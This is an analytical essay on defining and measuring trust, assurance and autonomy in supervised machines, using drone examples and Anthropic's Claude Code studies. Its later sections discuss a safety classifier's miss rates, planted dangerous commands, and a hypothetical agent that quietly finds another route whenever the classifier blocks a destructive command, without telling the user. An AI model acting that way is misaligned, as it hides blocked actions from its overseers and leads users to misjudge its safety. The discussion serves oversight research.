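Asking people for their general opinion of AI is a poor substitute for asking about a particular system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 demographically similar members of the public. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), the work indicates that training can make cadets more sceptical of an AI system's output while they stay broadly optimistic about the technology. A survey that measured only optimism would miss this increase in scepticism, which is the change that matters most to a commander.

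### Watching what people do

Behaviour logs avoid the problem of wording but are harder to interpret. Vereschak and her co-authors recommend calling them "trust-related behavioral measures", because people may act without trust or trust without acting. They use "compliance" for following a recommendation and "reliance" for asking for one, though they define the two words the other way round earlier in the same survey.

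A raw compliance rate can mislead even when everyone agrees on what compliance means. Someone who follows 60 out of 100 recommendations may appear to distrust the system, but if only those 60 were correct, that person judged all 100 correctly. The survey therefore recommends separately counting the wrong recommendations that people accept (overcompliance) and the correct ones that they reject (undercompliance). Only four of the 25 papers with behavioural measures made distinctions of this kind.

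In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues measured both what people said and what they did. In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain and used an automated aid to help them decide whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, describes the task as using 200 slides and a bar graph of the aid's and the participant's running error rates. Participants rated their trust in the aid and their reliance on it before and after the trials.

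The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

Israelsen and Ahmed cite Dzindolet's group for a different result, that performance feedback raised stated trust without a matching change in behaviour. In its own summary of the 2003 studies, the group does not mention this gap and describes trust as an important factor in decisions to rely on automation. Both results could be correct, because a running count of errors gives people different information from an explanation of why the errors occur. Still, the 2003 studies are better evidence that an explanation can move trust and behaviour together in the wrong direction than that trust and behaviour are unconnected.

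### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Lee and See link misuse to people inadvertently violating the automation's critical assumptions. In one of their examples, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft.

To explain such failures, they consider calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust reflects differences between the system's functions and changes in its capability over time.

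A supervisor can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose she expects much the same from a drone in all weathers:

| Wind | Inspections the drone completes | Inspections she expects it to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 99% | 86% |
| Moderate | 85% | 85% |
| Gusts | 70% | 83% |

If each kind of weather is equally common, both columns average just under 85 per cent, so her trust would look perfectly calibrated to a researcher who compared only the averages. But if her employer wants flights only in weather where the drone completes at least 80 per cent of inspections, she will send it out in gusts, which is misuse. If the minimum is 90 per cent, she will keep it on the ground even in light wind, which is disuse.

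This comparison is possible because her expectation and the drone's record are both percentages. Her willingness to depend on the drone shares no scale with that record. If she rates her trust at 5 out of 7, nobody can say which completion rate would make 5 the right answer. Vereschak and her co-authors also raise this difficulty. Many researchers therefore judge whether people relied on a system at the right moments, without defining the right amount of trust.

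### Scoring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively. Ten scored it using what the review calls the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view and two used the dominance view.

An example helps to show how they differ. A supervisor examines 100 photographs of a pipeline and decides whether each one shows a leak. She then sees the drone's verdict and makes a final decision:

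| Her first verdict | The drone's verdict | Photographs | Final decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The traditional view compares the drone's advice with her final decision. She accepted wrong advice 16 times out of 20, which is over-reliance, and rejected correct advice five times out of 80, which is under-reliance. But for ten of those 16 photographs she had already made the same mistake, so the drone's advice did not cause those ten errors.

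The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the photographs on which she and the drone agreed at first. It gives two scores:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first verdicts that she corrected after correct advice / all wrong first verdicts that met correct advice = 15/20 = 75%

Relative self-reliance = right first verdicts that she kept despite wrong advice / all right first verdicts that met wrong advice = 4/10 = 40%

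She is fairly good at accepting the drone's corrections but bad at rejecting its mistakes. Her final accuracy is 79 per cent, up from 70 per cent when she worked alone. The drone alone scores 80 per cent, so it would be slightly better to use it without her if the only aim were to classify photographs.

The dominance view classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision. She changed a wrong verdict to a right one on 15 photographs. The traditional view classes these changes as appropriate reliance, the appropriateness view as correct AI reliance, and the dominance view as "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance between studies has to check which view each study used.

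Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings cannot replace these scores. People may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, as the drone did on 70 of the 100 photographs. They may also have to rely on a system they distrust.

The scores are harder to obtain for a supervised machine. In 20 of the 22 studies, people made their own decision before seeing the advice, but a supervisor whose drone has already begun a detour has no initial decision to record. Twenty of the studies also relied on novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. A more practical method for a control room is to plant a fault and see whether the supervisor stops the machine. Planting harmless oddities as well would test whether she stops it too readily.

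### Longer turns and more interruptions

Coding agents are convenient for studying these measures because they log nearly everything they and their users do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action.

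The study measured the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the increase reflects a small number of very long turns.

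Turn length is closest to autonomy, particularly the part of the Colorado definition about extended periods. Anthropic acknowledges that it is an imperfect measure, because a faster model shortens turns and a more ambitious task lengthens them. If an agent did a 40-minute job two and a half times as fast, the turn would last 16 minutes, and its measured autonomy would fall by 60 per cent even though it needed no more help.

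The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models were not the only cause, and suggest that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent. That is plausible, but the curve could look the same if people set longer tasks for reasons unrelated to trust.

Two other figures compare users with different levels of experience, not the same users over time. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

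Automatic approval is a trust-related behaviour, but the headline of Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* equates it with trust. Some people may have changed the default setting only because the prompts annoyed them. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to depend on the agent from the start.

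Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, even though they also let it do more without approval, so an interruption is not always a sign of distrust. The researchers' explanation is that people change how they supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users step in when something goes wrong.

Approvals and interruptions both count as interventions. A beginner who approves 30 actions and interrupts none has intervened 30 times, while an experienced user who has every action approved automatically and interrupts twice has intervened twice. The interruption rate alone would wrongly suggest that the agent had less autonomy with the experienced user.

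Users also interrupt for different reasons. In 32 per cent of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, they had already received enough help to continue alone, which does not indicate a fault in the agent.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff come closer to showing whether supervisors intervene less because the system has improved or because they have become less careful. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone is unlikely to have doubled the success rate. But the two figures cover different sets of sessions, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks only, and Claude, the model behind the agent, judged which tasks succeeded.

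| Figure | What it mainly measures | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns | Autonomy in practice | Faster models, longer tasks |
| Share of sessions with full automatic approval | Trust-related behaviour | Annoyance at prompts, keener users |
| Share of turns that users interrupt | One kind of intervention | Harder tasks, a slow agent, a switch away from approving each action |
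| Interventions per session among staff | Autonomy in practice | Easier tasks, less attention |

No figure in the table measures trust directly, because nobody asked the users about it. None measures assurance either. To measure assurance, the company would have to vary what users learn about the agent, for instance by showing half of them its record on similar tasks, and then see whether this changed how willing they were to leave it alone.

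### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier replaces most requests for approval. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change partly by noting that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, because most commands are safe. If five commands in every 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent.

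Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, so they do not accept everything it proposes. They may be more alert when reading a plan, although people can reject one because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger.

The company's experiment avoids the problem of not knowing how many commands were dangerous. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The researchers then ran the classifier on the same commands.

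The testers stopped 143 commands and the classifier stopped 937. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and they stopped six that it would have allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

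The classifier alone stopped 89.0 per cent of the commands. If every command had needed to get past both the classifier and the human tester, the two would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The tester would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

People also stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all dangerous commands. An engineer who assumed that the two checks failed independently would have expected people to stop about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked less alarming to people.

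The testers' attention also declined. They stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code, and approving the command could not harm anyone, so they were hardly vulnerable by the standard of Vereschak and her co-authors. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

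The combined figure of 89.6 per cent also depends on the assumption that testers would behave the same way alongside a classifier. They might be less careful because the classifier could catch what they missed, or pay more attention because it would leave them with far fewer prompts to read.

The article does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands by mistake. A program that blocked every command would stop 100 per cent of dangerous ones but be useless, so this rate matters. In the terms used for human reviewers, the experiment measures overcompliance but not undercompliance. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely, but points out that the classifier still lets through 11 per cent of dangerous commands.

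Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or in how careful they were.

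### Is habitual approval trust?

In the experiment, 910 testers approved a dangerous command. Each of them depended on the agent, but their approval does not show whether they were willing to depend on it even though it might fail. A tester who read the command, saw the risk and assumed that the agent had a good reason for it would be trusting the agent. A tester who clicked without reading may have had no view of the agent. Others may have trusted, reasonably, that the vendor would not let anything bad happen in a paid study.

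Under Luhmann's distinction, habitual approval would count as confidence rather than trust, because the person has stopped considering the alternative. Under Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, the same habit would clearly be trust. The Colorado definition is closer to Luhmann's here, because being willing to depend on something "although it may fail" seems to require some awareness that it may.

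The decline from 17 to 5 per cent could reflect growing trust, since 50 harmless prompts are some evidence that the next one will be harmless. It could equally reflect boredom. Researchers could tell these apart by giving testers a break, which should restore their attention but leave their trust much as it was. They could also tell testers halfway through that the agent had recently deleted someone's files. Testers who approve commands because they trust the agent should then become more careful, while those who approve out of habit should change less.

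Choices that users make once, in advance, are probably better evidence of trust than repeated clicks. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks at some time or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Someone who changes such a setting has decided to do without the prompts, but may still feel uneasy and accept the risk only because the prompts are a nuisance. The short Colorado definition would count this as trust, but McKnight and Chervany's definition, which requires a feeling of security, would not.

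### A check that users never see

The classifier works in the background. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user for permission. A user may therefore work for weeks without noticing the classifier, and it is unclear whether such a check is an assurance.

The classifier counts as a soft assurance when users see it block something or read that it stopped 89 per cent of dangerous commands, because either may change their trust. It can also affect their trust indirectly by preventing accidents. But users who see only that no accidents have happened cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one with a good classifier.

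This confusion could be dangerous. Suppose that over three months the classifier blocks four destructive commands, and each time the agent finds a safer method without telling the user. The user concludes that the agent never attempts anything destructive and moves it to a setting where the classifier does not run. The user's trust was reasonable for the agent and classifier together but is too high for the agent alone. A weekly message listing the blocked commands would correct the mistake, and might well make the user less willing to depend on the agent.

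The classifier is a safeguard rather than evidence, so it is not a hard assurance, but its test results are evidence and can support a limited claim. If the 1,053 trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such commands that it blocks is about 87 to 91 per cent. The uncertainty would be greater if the vendor used only a few different commands, because repeated trials of the same command are not independent.

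The claim also covers only commands like those in the experiment. In a separate exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. An engineer quoting a single miss rate would have to explain why 11 or 7 per cent was the relevant one.

The published test results can serve as hard assurance for a company deciding whether to allow auto mode and as soft assurance for a programmer deciding whether to leave the agent alone.

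Auto mode also complicates the measurement of autonomy. Someone who used to approve 60 actions in a session may now intervene once. Under the Colorado definition, which counts only human interventions, the system has become far more autonomous, but the agent may be no more capable than before and the user may not trust it more. The system has improved if the classifier is part of it. If the classifier instead replaces the supervisor, a program now gives the agent as much supervision as a person used to. An engineer who reports a fall in interventions should therefore record whether an automatic check was running at the time.

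In the framework by V and colleagues, the severity of an agent's failures and the consistency of its behaviour matter more when no human reviews its work before it takes effect. People then need evidence of both, and an average block rate provides little, because one missed command may delete a temporary file while another may delete a company's customer records.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that they will do this better if they are rarely asked to, but even early in a session the testers let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. A company that followed the advice would therefore still need recent backups.

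## Whether each term should be given one fixed meaning

A company that buys inspection drones can put its own definitions of trust, assurance and autonomy into the contract, and only the manufacturer has to accept them. Deciding whether engineers, psychologists and regulators should all use the same definitions is much harder. Some scholars argue that a single meaning of "trust" would leave out too much of what people mean by the word. Tate would prefer designers to talk about something more specific than trust.

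### The case for fixed meanings

An operational definition ties a word to something that people can observe or measure. Without one, researchers can't easily combine their results. In 1975, Golembiewski and McConkie complained that measures of trust varied so much that the results of any two studies were not necessarily comparable. Suppose one laboratory measures trust by supervisors' scores on a questionnaire and finds that a new display raises it by 10 per cent. Another measures trust by the share of flights that supervisors leave uninterrupted and finds that the display lowers it by 10 per cent. Both may be right, but averaging the two results gives zero, which describes neither.

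Operational definitions also make requirements testable. No test could show that a drone had failed the requirement "supervisors shall trust the drone". A testable version might be "After two hours of training, at least 18 of 20 supervisors with a working override shall choose to leave the drone flying in a wind of 10 metres per second."

Separate terms can also help investigators find the cause of a failure. If a drone crashes in gusts while its supervisor leaves it flying, they can ask whether she did so because she was willing to depend on it or because she was busy, whether her screen showed the wind limit, and whether the drone should have handled the gusts without help. The answers may show that the problem was in staffing, the display or the flight planner. If the investigators blamed "a failure of trust", the owner would not know which of these to fix.

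Israelsen and Ahmed add that designers in several fields have developed assurances that are only informally connected to trust, so nobody knows how well their methods would work on other machines. Abeywickrama, LeClair and colleagues (2023) similarly call for standards and metrics for comparing the trustworthiness of autonomous systems across many applications.

However, laboratories that share a definition must also agree on the task and the stakes before they can compare results. Two laboratories could both define trust as willingness to depend, but one might ask about a £200 toy and the other about a £20,000 aircraft. Once a contract fixes a measure, the manufacturer also has a reason to aim at the measure itself. It might get the 18 supervisors it needs by telling each of them that everyone else had agreed to leave the drone flying.

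### A family of related terms

McKnight and Chervany also worry about comparing studies, but they do not think one narrow definition of trust is the answer. They describe how the sociologist Bernard Barber turned to a dictionary because he was dismayed by his own vague use of the word. Its first definition concerned reliance on the character, ability, strength or truth of a person or thing. Barber narrowed this to an expectation that a person will perform a role competently. His version was easier to study, but it no longer covered things or a person's character.

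A similar problem appears in research on love, where Fehr and Russell suspected that scientists had a much narrower concept of love than the people they studied. The difference matters because people act on their own concepts rather than a researcher's. A supervisor whose idea of trust includes the manufacturer's honesty may refuse to fly a drone after learning that the manufacturer hid a defect in another product. A questionnaire that asked only about her willingness to depend on the drone would record that she was unwilling but not why.

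Andrew Van de Ven warned that supporters of competing management theories make each theory more consistent by limiting its scope, and that their "impeccable micro logic" adds up to "macro nonsense". McKnight and Chervany apply this warning to trust, advising individual researchers to broaden their view of it and the field as a whole to settle on a manageable number of related meanings.

They list seven criteria for such a set of meanings. Among other things, the set should cover the most common scientific and everyday uses, allow measurement, be small enough to understand easily, and include meanings that lead to one another. The Colorado vocabulary does well on most of these criteria but badly on coverage, because it uses the word "trust" for only one meaning in the set.

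The disagreement is partly about labels. McKnight and Chervany define trusting intention as narrowly as an engineer would want, and Israelsen and Ahmed keep beliefs and disposition in their model. Calling willingness "trust" does little harm if beliefs have their own name and someone measures them. But if trust is the only term in a contract, the manufacturer has no reason to find out why supervisors are willing, and supervisors whose willingness rests on a false belief may lose it after the first accident.

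### Which trust, and when?

Bigley and Pearce doubt that researchers need to agree on a definition of trust. They argue that a definition broad enough for every use would be either too complicated to work with or too abstract to guide data collection. In their view, researchers have learned a good deal about particular problems involving trust, rather than about trust in general. They suggest asking "Which trust and when?" instead of "What is trust?"

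They sort research into three broad problems: how strangers deal with each other, how people who know each other deal with each other, and how firms organise transactions. A single project may need more than one definition. For example, to study cooperation during an employee's first year, they would consider using Rotter's definition of trust as a personality trait for the first weeks, when colleagues are strangers, and Gambetta's definition of trust as a calculation for later months. Someone studying new drone supervisors could do the same.

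Definitions of trust compete only when they address the same problem, and researchers should then test them against each other. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as a single willingness based on reasoned judgement, while Daniel McAllister distinguishes trust based on judgement from trust based on emotional bonds. Both definitions are meant to explain behaviour among colleagues, so Bigley and Pearce propose checking which better predicts how much colleagues cooperate. Bigley and Pearce see little point in testing McAllister's definition against that of the sociologist Lynne Zucker, who studied how institutions such as professions and regulations support a whole economy.

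A definition can change unnoticed when researchers borrow it for a new problem. Mayer and colleagues cite Rotter's work on strangers, but the trait in their model applies no matter how well two people know each other. Bigley and Pearce conclude that this trait is no longer the one Rotter described.

Their argument counts against a universal definition of trust, but it gives some support to a fixed definition for a single problem, such as predicting when a supervisor will take over from a machine. However, it is hard to decide where one problem ends and another begins. A trainer and an accident investigator may both want to know why a supervisor left a drone flying, but the trainer wants to change what the supervisor does next, while the investigator wants to explain what she did. They may need different definitions.

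### Can designers build trust in?

Tate argues that it is not useful to speak of trust in autonomous systems as if it were one thing. He would replace general talk of trust with a list of the people who need convincing, the claims that matter to them, the evidence for each claim and the confidence required. For the pipeline drone, part of the list might look like this, with confidence levels chosen only for illustration:

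| Who needs convincing | Claim | Evidence | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Crashes under warranty will cost less than the profit on sales | Crash rates in trials, repair prices | 80% |
| Buyer | The drone will find enough leaks in two years to repay its price | Trials on pipes with known leaks | 90% |
| Regulator | The drone will stay out of the airport's airspace | Radar records | 95% |
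| People living along the pipeline | A crash will not injure anyone | Tests of the parachute and the route | 99% |

The list shows why one piece of evidence cannot create "trust" in general. For example, radar records give the buyer no reason to believe that the drone finds leaks.

Tate also criticizes the common advice to "build in" trust. He quotes a technology chief at General Electric, who wrote that none of the potential of autonomous systems matters "unless you have built-in trust". Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger give a more detailed version of this advice in their "Trust V", a plan for engineering projects. They say that trust, like quality, must go into a system from the start instead of being "bolted on" later. They also say that customers, users and contractors should negotiate which methods to use.

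Tate replies that no known method lets designers create appropriate trust in advance. A tailor can make a garment durable and a watchmaker can make a watch accurate without anyone else's help, but trust depends on how other people respond, so developers have to find out by trial and error what those people need to see. Transparency does not remove the problem, because an explanation that helps an operator decide when to rely on a machine will often be the wrong one for a regulator. The word misleadingly suggests a clear window through which everyone sees the same truth.

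Tate is right that a manufacturer cannot guarantee trust. But the Trust V can be read more modestly, as advice to plan early for users' confidence, and Tate himself says that many problems between people and machines are too deep to fix by changing the training or controls after delivery. The drone's designer can build in an accurate wind warning, but not a supervisor's reaction to it. In the Colorado vocabulary, the warning is an assurance and the reaction is a change in trust.

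Tate's list also has to include something like trust. One of his conditions for trustworthiness is that people dependably use the system correctly, and he says this often depends on how ready they are to rely on it. He calls this readiness "operator trust" and considers it closest to the ordinary meaning of "trust". His proposal works well for deciding what evidence to collect, but a designer who wants to predict what the supervisor will do still needs a term for the supervisor's willingness to rely on the system.

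### Why agreement has not come

Researchers define trust differently partly because they study different things. A psychologist may assess a person, a sociologist an institution and a security engineer a component, and each can use "trust" sensibly without drawing on the others' definitions. McKnight and Chervany report that Lewis and Weigert thought the psychological and sociological meanings were too different in their foundations to compare.

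The meaning of "autonomous system" varies just as much. Máté and colleagues found that researchers use the term for anything from a simple automatic controller to a complex learning agent. The researchers also had different concerns about autonomy, such as reduced monitoring, opaque software or behaviour that changes over time. Existing lists of what makes a system trustworthy range from five characteristics to more than 40.

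Everyday usage also loosens the meanings of technical terms. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) defines trust as a belief that something is expected to be reliable, good and effective. It concludes that trust in a system should not exceed the system's trustworthiness, then restates this as a rule about how much authority to give the system. This changes the meaning of trust from belief to authority, and the two can differ. A regulator may believe that a drone is excellent and still limit it to daylight flights until it has a longer record.

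Even specialists sometimes use "trust" inconsistently. Máté and colleagues cite Lee and See for the description of trust as willingness to depend on a system, although Lee and See deliberately defined it as an attitude and kept intentions separate. Tate notes that Palmer and colleagues explain that they mean "trustable" systems, then immediately go back to writing about building in trust.

Official documents give these terms fixed meanings, but the meanings differ between documents. JFAC, a US defence organisation for software and hardware assurance, defines trust as a belief about another party's expected actions. It assumes that each party acts for the other's benefit, which a drone can hardly do. The ISO definition of assurance refers to justified confidence, while JFAC's refers only to "confidence in something".

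Definitions of autonomy also vary, in technical documents as well as in law. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017) defines it as a machine's ability to perform all or part of a task with no human intervention or substantially less of it. This is close to the Colorado definition but does not require an extended period. *Autonomy*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, uses the word for a technology's level of human-machine teaming, which includes two-way interaction. An engineer who measured autonomy by counting interventions would treat some of that interaction as a lack of autonomy.

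Different groups also expect different things of a "trustworthy" system. Máté and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Its users want clean floors, a robot that returns to its dock, and privacy, and they largely take electrical safety for granted. Certification agencies want evidence of electrical safety, a security analysis, and records of who has accessed the data. Under ISO/IEC TS 5723, a system is trustworthy if it can do what its stakeholders expect of it and people can check that it does. Both groups can accept this definition because it doesn't specify whose expectations must be met.

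Sellers have another reason to keep the word vague. A precise definition would make it easier for customers to discover that a "trustworthy" product had failed to meet it. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that a company whose customers trust a product too much would have to publicise its weaknesses to correct this, and would lose sales by doing so.

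### The spread of meanings in AI ethics

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics, AIES and FAccT. They began with 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that helped explain, measure or model it. They found seven themes in these papers' accounts of trustworthiness, including transparency, auditing, fairness, technical reliability and the human tendency to treat machines like people.

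Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, more than any other characteristic taken from the ISO specification. Accountability and explainability each appeared in 12, but safety and reliability each appeared in only three. An engineer who builds drones would probably reverse this order, because supervisors need a drone to avoid crashes more than they need it to explain them.

The review also found that researchers often confused trust with trustworthiness. Some measured trustworthiness by asking users' opinions or by counting how often users agreed with the AI. By these measures, a persuasive system that gave wrong answers could appear trustworthy. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly check that their measures were valid or that the system had the characteristics in question.

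These figures do not show how far specialists in supervised machines disagree, because the papers come from two conferences with a particular interest in ethics and the reviewers deliberately included some in which trustworthiness was a secondary topic. More encouragingly, when three of the reviewers independently classified a quarter of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they spent about two months discussing and revising the categories, it reached 0.91. A small group with a common task can evidently agree on what its terms cover, even when the papers it is reading use those terms differently.

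### "Trustworthy AI" in Europe

In April 2019, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The guidelines require such AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven more detailed requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. He regarded it as a marketing story invented by industry, and described the process as "ethics washing", meaning the use of talk about ethics to delay binding rules. He also complained that the group had softened its proposed "red lines", which would have ruled out uses such as lethal autonomous weapons. Ryan criticised the same guidelines in his argument against trusting machines.

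Defenders of the phrase can reply that the guidelines already address part of this objection. The glossary acknowledges that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and it applies the term to everyone involved in developing and using a system. It also defines trust as a set of beliefs, a willingness to depend, or both, much as McKnight and Chervany did. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, despite their faults. A broad label may also have practical advantages. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that a focus on compliance can encourage ethics washing, but they note that presenting trustworthiness as compliance can secure funding for work that a company would otherwise neglect.

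The EU's AI Act followed in 2024, making some requirements binding and listing the promotion of trustworthy AI among its purposes. This weakens the charge that the phrase served only to delay regulation, but does not settle what the phrase means. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act's approach confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. An authority may accept the risk that a drone will crash because its inspections are valuable, even though someone who lives under its route has good reason not to depend on it.

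Metzinger's objection is strongest when calling a machine trustworthy makes it harder to see who is responsible. A requirement that a named company keep records and let a person stop the machine is enforceable whether or not anyone calls the machine trustworthy. The word does more harm in an advertisement, because customers may think the law has certified much more than it has.

### Testing the three definitions

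A good design term should pass at least three tests. Engineers should be able to measure the quantity it names, that quantity should be able to vary while those named by the other terms stay fixed, and the term should exclude something. Trust, assurance and autonomy can pass the second test even if they are connected. Heating a gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure, but temperature and pressure are still separate quantities, because a heated gas can stay at the same pressure if it has room to expand.

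Engineers can measure trust, meaning willingness to depend, only indirectly. Israelsen and Ahmed hold that trust has several dimensions and that researchers must infer its direction and relative size from what people do or report. An engineer may therefore be able to show that a supervisor's trust rose, but not that it doubled.

Trust easily passes the test of separate variation, because a new supervisor may be less willing than her predecessor to depend on the same drone with the same display. Schmitz (2025), in research connected with an autonomous underwater vehicle, found that participants were more willing to delegate control when they kept a sense of personal agency, even if they could not intervene. The definition also excludes many cases. A supervisor who thinks the drone is reliable but refuses to fly it does not trust it in the Colorado sense, though she may well trust it in MITRE's.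 The main doubtful cases are people who approve actions out of habit and people whose willingness depends on a good stop button.

Assurance can also vary while trust stays fixed, because a supervisor may see a warning and still trust the machine as much as before. The definition of assurance does worse on the test of exclusion, because it includes anything about the machine that "can" affect trust. Even if a trial found that a warning had no effect on 100 supervisors, someone could still argue that it might affect the next one.

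Designers can repair the definition for a particular project by naming the feature, the users and the smallest effect that would count. Suppose that, under a contract, a wind warning counts as an assurance only if it changes the share of supervisors willing to fly in gusts by at least 10 percentage points. In a trial, 60 of 100 supervisors without the warning are willing, compared with 45 of 100 who see it. The difference is 15 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 29. The warning probably has some effect, but the manufacturer needs a larger trial to show that the effect is at least 10 points.

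Autonomy is the easiest of the three terms to measure because a log can record interventions and running time. But almost any system meets the definition unless a contract sets a point of comparison and a minimum running time. The contract should also count only the interventions that the machine needs. A nervous supervisor makes unneeded ones, and counting them would make measured autonomy depend on the supervisor's trust, so the term would fail the test of separate variation.

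For example, a contract might allow one necessary intervention for every 90 minutes of flight, or 200 over 100 three-hour flights. Supervisors intervene 260 times, and reviewers who watch the recordings judge that 180 of these interventions were necessary. They also find ten occasions when the drone needed help and did not get it. The drone therefore needed help 190 times and passes, although it would have failed if all 260 interventions had been counted. Reviewers may disagree about what was necessary, so the contract should also name who decides.
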